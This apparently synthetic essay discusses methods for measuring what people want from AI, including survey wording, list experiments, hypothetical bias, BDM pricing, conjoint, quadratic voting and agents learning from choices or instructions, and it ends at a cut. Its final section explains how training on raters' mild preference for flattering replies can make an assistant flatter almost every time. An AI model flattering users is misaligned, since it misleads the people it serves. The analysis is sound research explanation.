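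Researchers who want to track a trend also have to keep the wording the same. In Pew's surveys, the ratio of concerned to excited people rose from about two to one in 2021 to more than five to one in 2026. The 2021 question began with a short definition of AI and used the term "computer programs", so the change in wording may have contributed a little to the rise.

### Which answers to offer, and people with no settled view

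Some researchers leave out the neutral answer. *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), a study of AI-assisted writing, did this when it asked people for their view on remote work, citing earlier research that people pick the middle to avoid thinking. But someone who is still torn after thinking hard would have to state a preference she doesn't have. A compromise is to offer the neutral answer and then ask those who choose it which way they lean, if either.

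People who are torn also differ from people who don't know. Pew Research Center offers "equally positive and negative" as part of the scale and "not sure" separately below it. People who haven't heard of AI are a third group, since someone who doesn't know what to think of it may have heard a great deal about it. According to *Conditional Values* (2026), the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, lets people say they have not heard of AI and also has a "don't know" code. A developer that lumped all these people together couldn't tell whether it needed to explain its product better or offer a setting for each side.

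How researchers count people with no view can change the headline figure. If 45 of 100 respondents want memory off, 30 want it on and 25 have no view, then 45% of all respondents want it off, compared with 60% of those with a view. Researchers can report either figure if they say which it is, but they shouldn't present the 60% as a share of "the public", because it leaves out a quarter of the people asked.

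The share of people without a view depends on the topic. In surveys by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 8% were not sure about AI's overall impact on the country, but 33% were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating it. People can have a general feeling about AI and no opinion on a specific design or policy. Developers mostly need answers to specific questions, so they should expect many "not sure" answers.

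Even people who give an answer may give a different one later. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The share expecting AI to have a negative impact on the country fell only from 42% to 39%, but the correlation between individuals' two answers was only 0.64. Some people must have changed their minds in opposite directions, or not had a firm view in the first interview.

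Noise in the answers makes people's words look less connected to their behaviour than they are. Suppose the 0.64 is below 1 only because of noise, and a steady attitude has a true correlation of 0.5 with some behaviour. A survey that asks once would find a correlation of 0.5 × √0.64 = 0.4, even if the researchers measured the behaviour perfectly. Some of the change in the answers is likely to be real, so this calculation somewhat overstates the problem. Asking several related questions and averaging the answers reduces the noise.

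### Letting people answer in their own words

A list of answers covers only what the researchers thought of. PRISM, the survey of 1,500 online workers, instead asked people to write two to five sentences telling an AI how to behave. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, by Julia Sepúlveda Coelho and Scott Hale, sorts the replies by the values people requested. Truthfulness came first at 49%, followed by friendly helpfulness at 23%, usefulness and politeness at 22% each, and safety at 21%.

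The people who asked for truthfulness wanted different things. Most just used words like "factual" or "accurate". Others wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, to rely on experts and cite them, or to use findings that had been peer-reviewed or fact-checked. Some wanted knowledge even if it was unpopular. An assistant that sticks to expert consensus would please some of them and annoy others, although a questionnaire with a box for "truthful" would have counted them all as agreeing.

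People disagreed on other matters, such as whether an AI should seem human. Of the 15% who mentioned this, 57% wanted it to and 33% didn't. Respondents also attached conditions, such as that an AI should never sound human "unless otherwise asked". A developer could turn that into a default that users can change. It would be hard to work out such a condition from ratings of individual replies.

These percentages depend on how the researchers interpreted the text. A second person independently coded a tenth of the answers, and the two coders' agreement had a Cohen's kappa of 0.49. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and equals (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement). If each coder assigns a value to 20% of answers, they will agree by chance on 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 68% of them. A kappa of 0.49 then means they agree on about 84% of answers, but mostly that the value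 is absent. When one coder finds the value in an answer, the other does so only about 59% of the time. We therefore can't rank the values with 21%, 22% and 23% against each other, though truthfulness is far enough ahead that it probably does rank first.

People who want truthful answers may also fail to recognise them. The researchers checked 50 conversations that PRISM participants had with AI models and found 12 replies with factual claims, nine of which contained at least one error. In two cases, the participant had picked the reply with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens, but they show how a model trained on people's choices could become less truthful even if its users sincerely want the truth.

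### Interviewing 80,508 people

Interviews can reveal more than a survey's text box because the interviewer can ask what someone means. In December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to be interviewed by a version of Claude, and 80,508 people took part within a week. The interviewer asked a fixed set of questions and follow-ups that depended on the answers, which Claude then sorted into categories.

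Many people first said they wanted to be more productive, but when the interviewer followed up by asking what that would make possible, they talked about life outside work. Some wanted to automate emails so that they could spend more time with family. A questionnaire would probably have recorded only the emails. But people who are asked for a deeper hope will usually come up with one, so the interviews may make their wishes sound more profound than they normally are.

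The sample is well suited to learning the range of Claude users' hopes and fears, but it can't be used to estimate what the public thinks, because participants had to use Claude and be willing to talk to it about AI. Claude rated 67% of them as positive about AI overall, while only 29% of the heavy AI users in Annenberg's survey expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. The measures differ, but the gap is so large that self-selection probably explains part of it. The interviewer also asked about hopes before concerns, which Anthropic acknowledges may have encouraged people to dwell on the positive.

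Greater optimism among Claude users may explain only a small part of the gap between 22% and 64% on jobs. In the survey of Americans, 54% of those who used AI at work every day were worried about job loss, compared with 25% of North Americans in the interviews. If those two groups are roughly comparable, only about 10 of the 39 points between 64% and 25% come from asking users instead of the whole public.

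The format likely explains most of the rest. The survey showed people a list of 20 possible harms and counted them as worried about a harm if they were at least "somewhat worried". Every harm on the list worried at least a quarter of respondents. The interviewer instead asked an open question, and only one concern, unreliability, came up in more than a quarter of the interviews. The pattern is even clearer for privacy.

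| Study | What people did | Result for privacy |
|---|---|---|
| *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* | Described how an AI should behave | 2% asked for it |
| Anthropic's interviews | Said how AI could develop in ways they wouldn't want | 13% raised privacy or surveillance |
| Annenberg's survey | Rated AI's likely impact on privacy and data security | 69% expected a negative impact |

The three results come from different people answering different questions, so they aren't repeated measurements of one opinion. But a developer who saw only the first row might conclude that hardly anyone cares about privacy. That question asked about an AI's character, while privacy is more about what the company does with people's data. People also tend not to mention things they take for granted. Open questions show what comes to mind, while lists show what people will endorse once reminded, so a study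 of what people want from AI should normally include both, with the open question first.

Asking about priorities gives yet another result. In Anthropic's survey, 27% of Americans put slowing AI development for safety among their top three ways to ensure that AI benefits humanity. When Quinnipiac University asked in September 2026 what AI companies should do about the pace of development, 30% said companies should stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% said they should slow down. Opinion may have changed in the months between the surveys, but people can also support a slowdown and still think three other things matter more.

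The hopes people stated also depended on how they were asked. The interviewer asked, "If you could wave a magic wand, what would AI do for you?" Only 9% of people mainly wanted AI to solve society's problems, such as disease and poverty. In the survey, 48% put curing diseases among their top three hopes for AI. These results don't conflict, because the words "for you" invite a personal answer and the interview allowed only one main hope per person.

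### Answers that make people look good

People also hide things from researchers. Social desirability bias is the tendency to give answers that make one look good. Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Desirability Atlas*, reviewed studies that checked people's answers against records. In one, 85% of Ugandan businesses that had evaded tax denied it. The review distinguishes three motives: fear of consequences such as punishment, fear of what others will think, and the wish to think well of oneself.

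Using AI can be embarrassing as well. In *Underreporting of AI use* (2024), Yier Ling, Alex Kale and Alex Imas surveyed 338 university students. About 60% said they used AI, but students estimated that about 90% of their peers did. University of Chicago's *Are Students Hiding Their AI Use?* explains that both figures should describe the same population and so should be similar. When the researchers asked students to explain the gap, many mentioned shame and the fear of seeming incompetent.

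Students may also overestimate how much others use AI, as they often do with alcohol. If The Hechinger Report describes the question correctly, students were asked whether "the average student" uses AI. If 60% of students use AI, then a typical student uses it, and everyone who knows this should say yes, so 60% and 90% could both be accurate. The students' explanations are decent evidence that some of them feel ashamed of using AI, but we can't tell from the 30-point gap how many lied.

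### Working out a list experiment

A list experiment lets people admit something without revealing it to the researcher. Suppose a developer wants to know how many people have used a chatbot for companionship. It randomly divides respondents into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I have flown in the past year", and says how many are true, but not which ones. The other group does the same with those four statements plus a fifth, "I have used an AI chatbot for companionship".

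If the first group averages 1.9 and the second averages 2.3, the extra statement added 0.4 per person, which means 40% have used a chatbot for companionship. If only 25% say so when asked directly, the estimated under-reporting is 15 percentage points. The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change their answers to the other four.

The privacy makes the estimate much noisier. With 500 people in each group and a typical standard deviation of about 1 in the counts, the 40% estimate has a 95% confidence interval from about 28% to 52%. Narrowing this to three points either way would take about 8,500 people in each group, while a direct question with a result of 25% needs only about 800 people in total for the same precision.

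*Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era* (Nguyen and Goto, 2024) reports a list experiment with 1,386 Vietnamese students. Students said that an average of 1.821 statements applied to them when the list left out a statement about having cheated with ChatGPT, and 2.058 when the list included it, which implies that 23.7% had cheated. Only 9.6% admitted it when asked directly. The 14-point gap is statistically significant, but its confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 28 points. The method worked even less well for small groups. The paper's figures imply that about −10% of female students in their first two years had cheated.

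Oddly, 22.5% of the students openly said they intended to cheat with ChatGPT, and the list experiment gave nearly the same figure. Perhaps students had less reason to hide their plans because universities can punish them for past cheating but not for intending to cheat.

A higher estimate isn't necessarily more accurate, because some people misunderstand the task or don't bother to count. People who pick a number at random average 2 when there are four statements and 2.5 when there are five, and that difference of 0.5 looks the same as if half of them had done the sensitive thing. Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that had compared list experiments with individual records, and direct questions were more accurate in both. In the Ugandan tax study, about 18% of admissions were false in the list experiment, compared with 5% when people were asked directly.

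A list experiment can also miss most of the behaviour it is meant to detect. Sehgal and colleagues asked 2,500 Prolific workers whether they had ever used AI to help complete a study. The list experiment put the share at 14% and the direct question put it at 11%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Yet chat histories shared by weekly ChatGPT users showed that 68% of them had done so. About 63% of the surveyed workers also used ChatGPT at least weekly, so if they behaved like the people who shared their histories, at least 43% of the sample should have said yes. Some may have denied using AI because they feared losing their accounts, but many had probably forgotten. The workers in the chat data had completed an average of about 1,750 studies each, and most had used AI in very few of them.

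Anonymity doesn't help people remember, or admit something they won't admit to themselves. It also can't correct a sample that leaves out the people who matter, or give someone a settled view on a feature she has never thought about. And because a list experiment hides each person's answer, a developer can't use it to check whether the people who say they want something go on to choose it.

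## Using choices with real consequences

The most direct way to check whether people want what they say they want is to let them choose it and live with the result. If someone says she would pay $5 a month for an assistant that stores none of her data, researchers can offer her one at that price. This costs more than a questionnaire and works only for things the researchers can deliver. Whether it is worth doing depends on how wrong hypothetical answers usually are.

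### How much people overstate

Economists have mostly studied the gap between what people say and what they do, called hypothetical bias, with money. According to Crane's *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to* (2018), interest in this bias goes back to the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989, when lawyers had to work out what cleaning up the Alaskan coast was worth. A clean coastline has no market price, so surveys were the obvious source, and a lot of money depended on whether people would actually pay what they said.

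People often say that survey respondents overstate what they would pay by a factor of two or three. The economists John List and Craig Gallet found an average factor of about three in a 2001 meta-analysis of 29 experiments. Murphy, Allen and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, later showed that some of the 2001 paper's conclusions were fragile. For example, the finding that bias is worse for willingness to accept than for willingness to pay depended on two extreme results from one study, which had used different methods for the hypothetical and the real values.

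Murphy and his co-authors included only willingness-to-pay studies that used the same method to measure what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. In 83 comparisons from 28 studies, the stated amount averaged 2.60 times the actual amount, but the median ratio was only 1.35. The mean is higher because of a few very large ratios, including one of 25.

Other reviews don't agree on a single number either. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) analysed 131 studies, and Crane reports an overall gap of almost twofold. Kanya (2019) reviewed 50 papers and found an average ratio of 3.2, ranging from 0.7 to 11.8. But *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt) found an average overstatement of only 21% across 77 studies.

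Suppose respondents say they would pay $12 for a private version of an assistant. Dividing by 1.21 gives about $9.90, and dividing by 3.2 gives $3.75. The lower ratio is the better starting point because a paid version is a consumer good. The bias is probably larger for a rule that protects everyone. List and Gallet found more bias for public goods than for private ones, and Murphy and colleagues found the same when they rechecked the data.

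A developer shouldn't assume that answers about a small amount, such as a $5 subscription, are accurate. Murphy and colleagues write that a stated $10 involves essentially no bias, while a stated $32.50 is about double what people would pay. The first claim doesn't match their simplest equation, ln(actual) = 0.199 + 0.498 ln(stated) + 0.046 (ln(stated))², which converts a stated $10 into an actual $4.90. Some of the increase in bias with the amount could also be an artefact, because a study whose stated values are high by chance will also have a high ratio of stated to actual values. There may still be a real effect, since Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias for expensive products.

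Researchers can reduce the bias in several ways without charging anyone. They can warn respondents that people tend to exaggerate in surveys and ask them not to. This is usually called a "cheap talk" script, confusingly, since it is meant to prevent cheap talk in the ordinary sense. Crane reports that such warnings reduced the gap by 41%. If people say they would pay $12 but would really pay $6, that brings their answer down to about $9.50. Asking respondents how certain they are reduced the gap by 99%, and stressing that their answers matter reduced it by 95%.

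The 99% is less impressive than it sounds. Researchers typically count a "yes" only if the respondent's certainty rating reaches a cut-off, and when they have data on real purchases, they can choose a cut-off that fits it. A developer asking about a product that doesn't exist yet has no purchase data to guide that choice.

Warnings have a different problem because they can look successful just by lowering answers, even ones that weren't too high. Penn and Hu (2019), in *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias*, found that warnings work better where the actual bias is larger, which is reassuring. They also suggest that some earlier studies found no effect because there was little bias to remove.

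### Why it matters that answers count

Carson and Groves (2007), in *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions*, worked out how a self-interested person would answer a survey. In their theory, a person's response depends on whether they think it will affect anything. In a later commentary, *Incentive and information properties of preference questions*, they call a question "consequential" if respondents believe that their answers might influence a decision they care about. If the answers can't influence anything, any answer is as good as any other to the respondent, so economic theory makes no prediction.

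Suppose a group votes on whether everyone should pay $10 for some item. Let v be the item's dollar value to one voter, q the chance that her vote decides the result, and p the chance that the organisers carry out the result. Voting yes instead of no gains her q × p × (v − 10) on average, so she should vote yes if v is above 10 and no if it is below 10. Lowering p from 100% to 20% shrinks the gain or loss but doesn't change its sign. She loses her reason to answer truthfully only when p is zero.

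This argument holds only under certain conditions. The question must be a choice between two options, and more support for an option must not make it less likely to be adopted. The proposal must require everyone to pay if it passes. The vote must also not affect any other offer people might get.

Carson, Groves and colleagues (2004), in *Probabilistic Influence and Supplemental Benefits*, tested the theory at a sports card show in Tucson. Groups of visitors voted on whether everyone in the room would pay $10 and get a ticket stub from the game at which the baseball player Cal Ripken Jr. set a new record for consecutive games played. In some groups, the roll of a ten-sided die then determined whether a successful vote would count. In two others, people had a chance of getting the stub free if the vote passed.

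| Chance that people pay $10 if the vote passes | What happens otherwise | Voted yes |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Does not apply | 44 of 96 (46%) |
| 80% | No payment, no stub | 19 of 46 (41%) |
| 50% | No payment, no stub | 25 of 52 (48%) |
| 20% | No payment, no stub | 22 of 50 (44%) |
| 0% (purely hypothetical) | No payment, no stub | 35 of 58 (60%) |
| 80% | Everyone gets a free stub | 32 of 55 (58%) |
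| 20% | Everyone gets a free stub | 35 of 49 (71%) |

People voted much the same way whether their vote was certain to count or had a 20% chance of counting, and more of them voted yes when it couldn't count. The last two rows show people misstating their preferences when they gain by it. With a 20% chance of having to pay, the stub costs $2 on average, so anyone who thinks it is worth more than $2 has a reason to vote yes. With an 80% chance, it costs $8 on average, and fewer people voted yes.

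The evidence that a small chance of a vote counting works as well as certainty is weaker than it appears in the table. The groups were small, so the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the 20% and 100% votes runs from about −19 to +15 percentage points. The difference between the purely hypothetical vote and the votes that could count, taken together, is statistically significant, but its interval is also wide, from about 1 to 29 points. Everyone also received $10 for taking part, which was the price of the stub, and people may spend money they have just been given more freely than their own.

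Carson and Groves object to the term "hypothetical bias" because many experiments compare real payments with answers to questions that respondents know are inconsequential. They think we can't learn anything from such experiments about surveys that people expect someone to use. They have a point, but it doesn't help much with the typical product survey, which is consequential and also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Suppose a company asks, "Would you pay $5 a month for a version that stores nothing?" Someone who might want it one day should say yes, because that makes the company more likely to build it and she doesn't have to buy it. Carson and Groves predict that people will exaggerate in this case.

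A question about a rule for all users comes closer to meeting their conditions. A company could ask whether it should add $1 to everyone's monthly bill and stop storing personal details, and commit in advance to following the majority vote. Nobody could vote yes and then avoid paying. But adding a third option would give some people a reason to vote for something other than their first choice. Someone who most wants all data deleted and least wants it kept forever might vote for keeping it for a year if she thinks deletion can't win.

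Even a well-designed yes/no question shows only whether the feature is worth more or less to each person than one price. To learn how demand changes with price, the company has to ask different groups about different prices, which takes a large sample. It must also be honest about how much the answers count. Telling respondents that they will decide the matter when the company has already decided it would be wrong, and they might not believe it. It is worth asking respondents at the end whether they expected anyone to act on their answers.

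### Asking for an amount, with a random price

The random-price sale that served earlier as an example of an incentive-compatible method is the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, which three researchers introduced in 1964. It gets an amount from each person instead of a yes or no. For a month of a storage-free assistant, it would go like this:

1. The researcher gives the participant $10 and explains what the storage-free version does.
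2. The participant names the most she would pay for it.
3. The researcher draws a price at random between $0 and $10.
4. If the price is no higher than the amount she named, she buys the month at the drawn price. Otherwise she keeps the $10 and the ordinary assistant.

Her answer decides whether she buys but not how much she pays, so she does best by saying what the month is really worth to her. Suppose that is $6. If she says $8 and the price comes out at $7, she has to pay $7 for something worth $6. If she says $4 and the price comes out at $5, she misses a purchase that would have left her $1 better off. Saying $6 avoids both mistakes.

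Naming the wrong amount costs her little on average. If every price between $0 and $10 is equally likely and she names an amount b, her average gain is (6b − b²/2)/10 dollars. This is highest at b = 6, where it equals $1.80. At $4 or $8 it is $1.60, so being $2 out in either direction costs her 20 cents, and being $1 out costs her 5 cents. She therefore does best by naming her true value, but has little financial incentive to think carefully about what it is.

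The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak (BDM) method also works only if people understand it. Cason and Plott (2012), in *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition of the BDM Method*, used it to measure the value of a card that participants could exchange for $2 in cash. The answer should have been $2, but the procedure didn't produce it. Some participants seemed to think they were in an ordinary auction, where you get or pay the amount you name, so it makes sense to adjust that amount in your favour. Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019), in *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, broadly replicated the result.

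People can learn the procedure, though. In a field test in rural Uganda by Burchardi and Gulesci, 86% of participants named the best possible amount for a voucher whose value they knew. A developer could run the same check first with a voucher worth $2. Participants who don't name $2 need another explanation before they put a price on the storage-free month, and if many of them still get it wrong, their prices for the month won't be very reliable.

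Two other problems remain even when everyone understands the procedure. It assumes that people know how much they value what is offered, which is doubtful for a feature they have never used. And even when real money makes people answer honestly, their answers can depend on the starting point, so the researcher may have helped to create the value they report. The women with the gift cards, for example, valued anonymity far more if they already had it.

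### Choosing between whole products

People usually choose between products that differ in several ways at once, and a conjoint experiment imitates this. Respondents see two versions of an assistant side by side and pick the one they prefer. The price, memory setting, storage period and other features of each version vary at random. Each respondent makes several of these choices.

Since the features vary independently, the analysis can be quite simple. Suppose people choose an assistant with memory off by default over one with it on 58% of the time. The two assistants' other features are equally good on average, so the 16-point difference between 58% and 42% is due to the memory setting. Researchers can compare this with the effect of a $2 price difference to see which matters more.

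Conjoint choices are normally hypothetical, so they may not match real ones. Switzerland provided an unusually good test, because some of its municipalities used to hold referendums on whether individual foreign residents should become citizens. Voters received official descriptions of the applicants, including where they came from. In *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) showed similar descriptions to survey respondents from the same population and compared how much each characteristic affected the survey choices and the votes.

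How closely the survey results matched the real votes depended on the survey's format. The closest match came from the design in which respondents compared two applicants side by side. On average, its estimates of the characteristics' effects were within two percentage points of the effects in the real votes.

This is impressive, especially as people have a motive to hide prejudice in a survey. But the real voters were also reading short descriptions of strangers, and the result had little effect on most of their lives, whereas someone choosing an assistant will use it every day. *Validating a willingness to share measure of a vignette experiment* gives a theoretical reason to expect stated intentions to match behaviour better when little is at risk.

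The Swiss test also compared only the effects of characteristics, not the overall level of support. When respondents must pick one of two applicants, half of all applicants are chosen, however many the voters would reject. Similarly, a conjoint experiment can show that storage matters more than tone of voice without showing how many people would buy the product. This may be why reviews disagree about the method. Penn and Hu found that choice experiments reduce hypothetical bias, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found that indirect methods, which include conjoint analysis, overstate willingness to pay for consumer goods more than direct questions do. A developer who needs a sales forecast should check the predicted demand against at least some real purchases.

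The average effect can also favour the option that most people like less, if some people care much more than others. Imagine that 60 of 100 respondents slightly prefer memory off, and the other 40 always choose memory on, whatever the price. The 60 pick the cheaper assistant whenever prices differ, and use memory only to break ties. If prices are equal in half of the pairs, these 60 choose the assistant with memory off in 75% of pairs. Across all 100 respondents, that assistant is chosen only 45% of the time, although 60% prefer it. That could be sensible if the developer wants strong preferences to count for more, but it doesn't mean that most people want memory on.

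### Measuring how strongly people feel

Quadratic voting is a way to ask directly how strongly people feel. Each respondent gets a budget of, say, 100 credits to spend on votes for or against several proposals. Casting n votes on a proposal costs n² credits, so one vote costs 1 credit, two cost 4, and three cost 9. On an ordinary rating scale, by contrast, a respondent can call everything "very important" without giving anything up.

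Casting n votes on a proposal costs n² credits so that people will spread their votes in proportion to how much they care. The nth vote on a proposal costs 2n − 1 credits, so each extra vote costs more than the last. A respondent gets the most from her credits when the last credit she spends on each proposal benefits her equally. If she cares about two proposals in the ratio 4 to 3, and not at all about the rest, she should cast 8 votes on the first and 6 on the second, which costs 64 + 36 = 100 credits. If every vote cost the same, she would do best to spend all her credits on her favourite proposal.

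Quadratic voting takes more effort than ticking boxes, but people seem about as likely to finish the survey. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to Understanding Survey Response* reports that 65% of people completed a survey with quadratic voting, compared with 68% for one with ordinary rating scales. The people who completed each version were also demographically similar.

The credits have no value outside the survey, so spending them isn't a real sacrifice in the way that giving up $7 is. It only forces people to choose between their own priorities. Everyone also gets the same 100 credits, however strongly they feel about the subject. A woman who needs to keep her location secret from a stalker and someone who finds location reminders mildly annoying could both spend all their credits on location data. Quadratic voting can show that location data matters most to each of them, but not that it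 matters more to the woman.

### Teaching an AI agent with choices or words

All these methods produce averages that a company can use, but an AI agent that acts for one person needs to know what that person wants. The experiment by Ellis and Huang is the best direct comparison of two ways to tell it, through the person's past choices or through written instructions. Its agents correctly predicted 74% of a participant's later lottery choices from her 13 earlier ones, and 71% from her instructions. An agent that knew nothing about her got 65% right. The choices therefore added nine percentage points and the instructions added six. These gains are much smaller than the raw accuracies, which makes the three-point difference between the two methods more important.

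Participants had to spend at least a minute writing the instructions and could see their earlier choices as they wrote. They then picked which of the two agents should act for them and made 13 new choices, without being told that the agents would be judged against these. For the bonus, the researchers randomly picked one of four sets of 13 decisions and paid out one lottery from it. One set was the participant's own new choices. The others came from the agent given their past choices, the agent given their instructions, and whichever agent they had picked.

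The bonuses were real, but they gave people little reason to write good instructions. If someone had improved her instructions enough for the agent to predict three more choices in a hundred, the lottery behind her bonus would have changed in about one case in 130, or one in 70 if she had picked that agent. People may therefore have written weak instructions because of limited effort as well as limited ability.

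Two hard choices, or two from a set designed to expose inconsistencies, were enough for the agent to do as well as it did with the instructions. Two easy ones, in which one lottery was clearly better, brought it only to 68%. This makes sense, since a choice that nearly everyone makes the same way reveals little about any one person. A standard economic formula with a single measure of each participant's attitude to risk did as well as the AI, at 75%, so for simple gambles, at least, the data mattered more than the sophistication of the method.

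Claude Opus 4.5, the model behind the agents, also wrote its own description of each participant's preferences, and agents that read these got 73% right. Ellis and Huang conclude that people struggle to put their preferences into words. But Claude based each description on a record of behaviour, the same 13 choices, and wrote about 1,500 characters, while participants wrote about 240. Its better result therefore doesn't show that participants had those preferences in mind and couldn't express them. The quality of the summary also depends on the model. In a replication with GPT-5.4, agents that read the model's descriptions got only 71% right, no better than with people's own.

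Participants weren't good at choosing whether their agent should learn from what they did or follow what they wrote, which weakens the case for letting users decide. Among those for whom one agent did better, 56% picked the better one, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance. Most people picked the agent they expected to do better, but their expectations were often wrong, and they greatly overestimated the difference.

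The two agents disagreed on about a quarter of the questions. Given both the choices and the instructions, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. A company that gives its agent both kinds of information therefore partly decides, perhaps without knowing it, which one the agent follows when they conflict by choosing the model.

#### Are later choices the right standard?

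Lotteries are a clean but narrow test, because the amounts and probabilities are on the screen and the choices affect nobody else. Most of what people want from an assistant is not like this. A user's past purchases may show that she likes cheap flights, but they can't show whether she wants the assistant to tell her mother about the trip.

It is also debatable whether an agent should match what people choose later. Ellis and Huang included choices on which people are known to make mistakes. Suppose someone prefers $6 for certain to an 80% chance of $8. In the standard theory, this means u(6) is greater than 0.8 × u(8), where u is how much she values each amount and u(0) is zero. If both chances are divided by four, she chooses between a 25% chance of $6 and a 20% chance of $8. Dividing both sides of the inequality by four doesn't change which is bigger, so she should still choose the $6,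 but many people switch to the $8.

About three-quarters of the participants showed at least one inconsistency like this, and the advantage of past choices came mainly from these participants. Each extra inconsistency lowered the accuracy of the agent using written instructions by about 4.1 percentage points, and that of the agent using past choices by 2.6. Among participants with no inconsistencies, the two agents did not differ significantly.

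Ellis and Huang favour the interpretation that these people have complicated preferences that are hard to describe. But someone could also write down a rule she believes in, such as "take the better average", and then break it. The test would then mark the agent that copies her slips right and the agent that follows her rule wrong. To find out which has happened, researchers could show each participant the questions on which her two agents disagreed and ask which answer she stands by. Ellis and Huang acknowledge that a person's true preferences may be unclear when temptation or the wish to look good makes her choices differ from what she says, and they leave such cases to future research.

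### Moral choices

The wish to look good matters most on moral questions, where researchers can also least often use real consequences. The largest collection of answers to such questions comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked people whom a self-driving car should spare when it can't avoid killing someone. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. People tended to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

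In the same year, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets tested whether such answers predict what people do. In their study, *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, participants stood in front of two cages, one with five mice and one with a single mouse. They were told that a machine would give the five mice a painful shock unless they pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse. No mouse received a shock. Of the people who faced this choice, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who imagined it said they would. People's answers to standard written dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button.

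The imagined version, which is the closest comparison to the real choice, correctly predicted what most people did. The standard dilemmas were about human lives, so their failure to predict what people did with mice may partly reflect another mismatch between question and act. The result also depends on participants believing the shock was real.

These results are a good reason not to treat the Moral Machine as a forecast of how people would drive. It is less clear whether they also count against using it to design cars. The website asked what the car should do, and a considered view about a rule for all cars could be a better guide than what someone does with a button and a few seconds to think. A more serious concern is that people clicking through a game may not have thought carefully about their answers, and that the players chose to take part.

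A small chance of real consequences may not solve the problem here, although it does in Carson and Groves's theory. *Social preferences or sacred values?* (Chen and Schonger, 2022) studies people who care about making the right decision in itself, as well as about its consequences. Suppose doing the right thing would cost someone $10 if her decision takes effect, and choosing it is worth $2 to her whether or not it does. If her decision takes effect with probability p, her expected gain from choosing the right thing is 2 − 10p dollars, so she chooses it when p is below 20% and acts selfishly when p is higher. A survey with a 10% chance of counting would record her as principled, although she would act selfishly if her decision were certain to count.

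Researchers can check for this by randomly varying the chance that a choice takes effect, as in the ticket-stub experiment. If people's moral choices change with that chance, the researchers shouldn't treat the low-stakes answers as equivalent to real ones. They would still have to decide which to use. The selfish choice predicts a person's behaviour better, but the principled one may be closer to what she would support as a rule for everyone.

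### When real stakes are impossible

Nobody can run an experiment in which participants choose between real levels of risk to their whole country. A company can sell one person a more private assistant, but it can't sell her protection from an AI-assisted attack on the power grid while leaving her neighbours without it. Market behaviour doesn't help much either, because there are no purchases to observe. Environmental economists have long had the same problem, for instance when measuring how much people value a wilderness they will never visit. According to *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, surveys are often the only way to measure such values.

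The researchers can still make the survey consequential by giving the results to people who will use them, and telling respondents so. They can describe a specific policy with a compulsory cost, such as a tax or a higher price for every user, and ask for a yes or no. They can sometimes check the method later against a real vote on a similar question. Carson and Groves report that polls taken shortly before a referendum predict the result well on average, and that in the few direct comparisons available, answers to their kind of survey question also closely match referendum votes.

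None of this helps people understand very small probabilities. A one-in-100,000 yearly chance of a disaster that kills a million people amounts to ten expected deaths a year, and a one-in-10,000 chance amounts to a hundred. Most respondents see both as "very unlikely", so they can answer honestly, believe that their answers count, and still give the same figure for removing either risk.

Researchers can test for this by asking one random group about the smaller risk and another about the larger one. If both groups are willing to pay about $20 a year, they are probably expressing general support for safety, and a government shouldn't use the $20 figure to calculate how much to spend on reducing either risk.

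## Reading preferences from use and ratings

Surveys and experiments cost money, but a company that runs an AI assistant gets a record of what its users click on, whether they come back and which replies they rate highly almost for free. Some developers also train their models on this record. Misreading it can then do more damage than misreading a survey, because someone may question a bad survey report before acting on it, while a bad training signal changes how the assistant treats every user.

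### What each signal records

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Click | An option looked attractive before the user saw what it led to | Whether she was glad afterwards |
| Return visit | She came back | Whether she came back from satisfaction, habit or lack of anything better |
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | Her opinion of one reply, usually just after reading it | Everyone who doesn't bother to rate, and whether the advice worked |
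| Pairwise comparison | Which of two replies a rater prefers | Whether either is any good, and what happens to someone who acts on it |

Suppose a user asks whether to resign after a row with her boss, and is shown two replies to rate. One tells her she deserves better and should go. The other asks how many months she could live on her savings. She will probably rate them within a minute, long before she knows whether resigning was a good idea, so her ratings will fully reflect how pleasant the first reply was to read but will reflect the consequences only as far as she can foresee them. Whether she uses the AI again is later evidence, but she might return because the advice worked or because she is now unemployed and has nobody else to talk to.

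Training can turn raters' slight preference for one kind of reply into something the assistant does almost every time. If raters prefer a flattering reply to a plainer one in 55% of comparisons, the usual formula for pairwise comparisons scores the flattering reply only ln(55/45), or about 0.2, higher. In the standard idealised account of training, the odds of giving the higher-scoring reply are multiplied by e^(d/k), where d is the difference in score and k is how firmly the developer holds the model to its original behaviour. If the assistant starts out giving both replies equally often and k is 0.05, the odds become about 55 to 1. The trained assistant then gives the flattering reply 98% of the time, although raters preferred the other reply in 45% of comparisons.

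### A user with two minds

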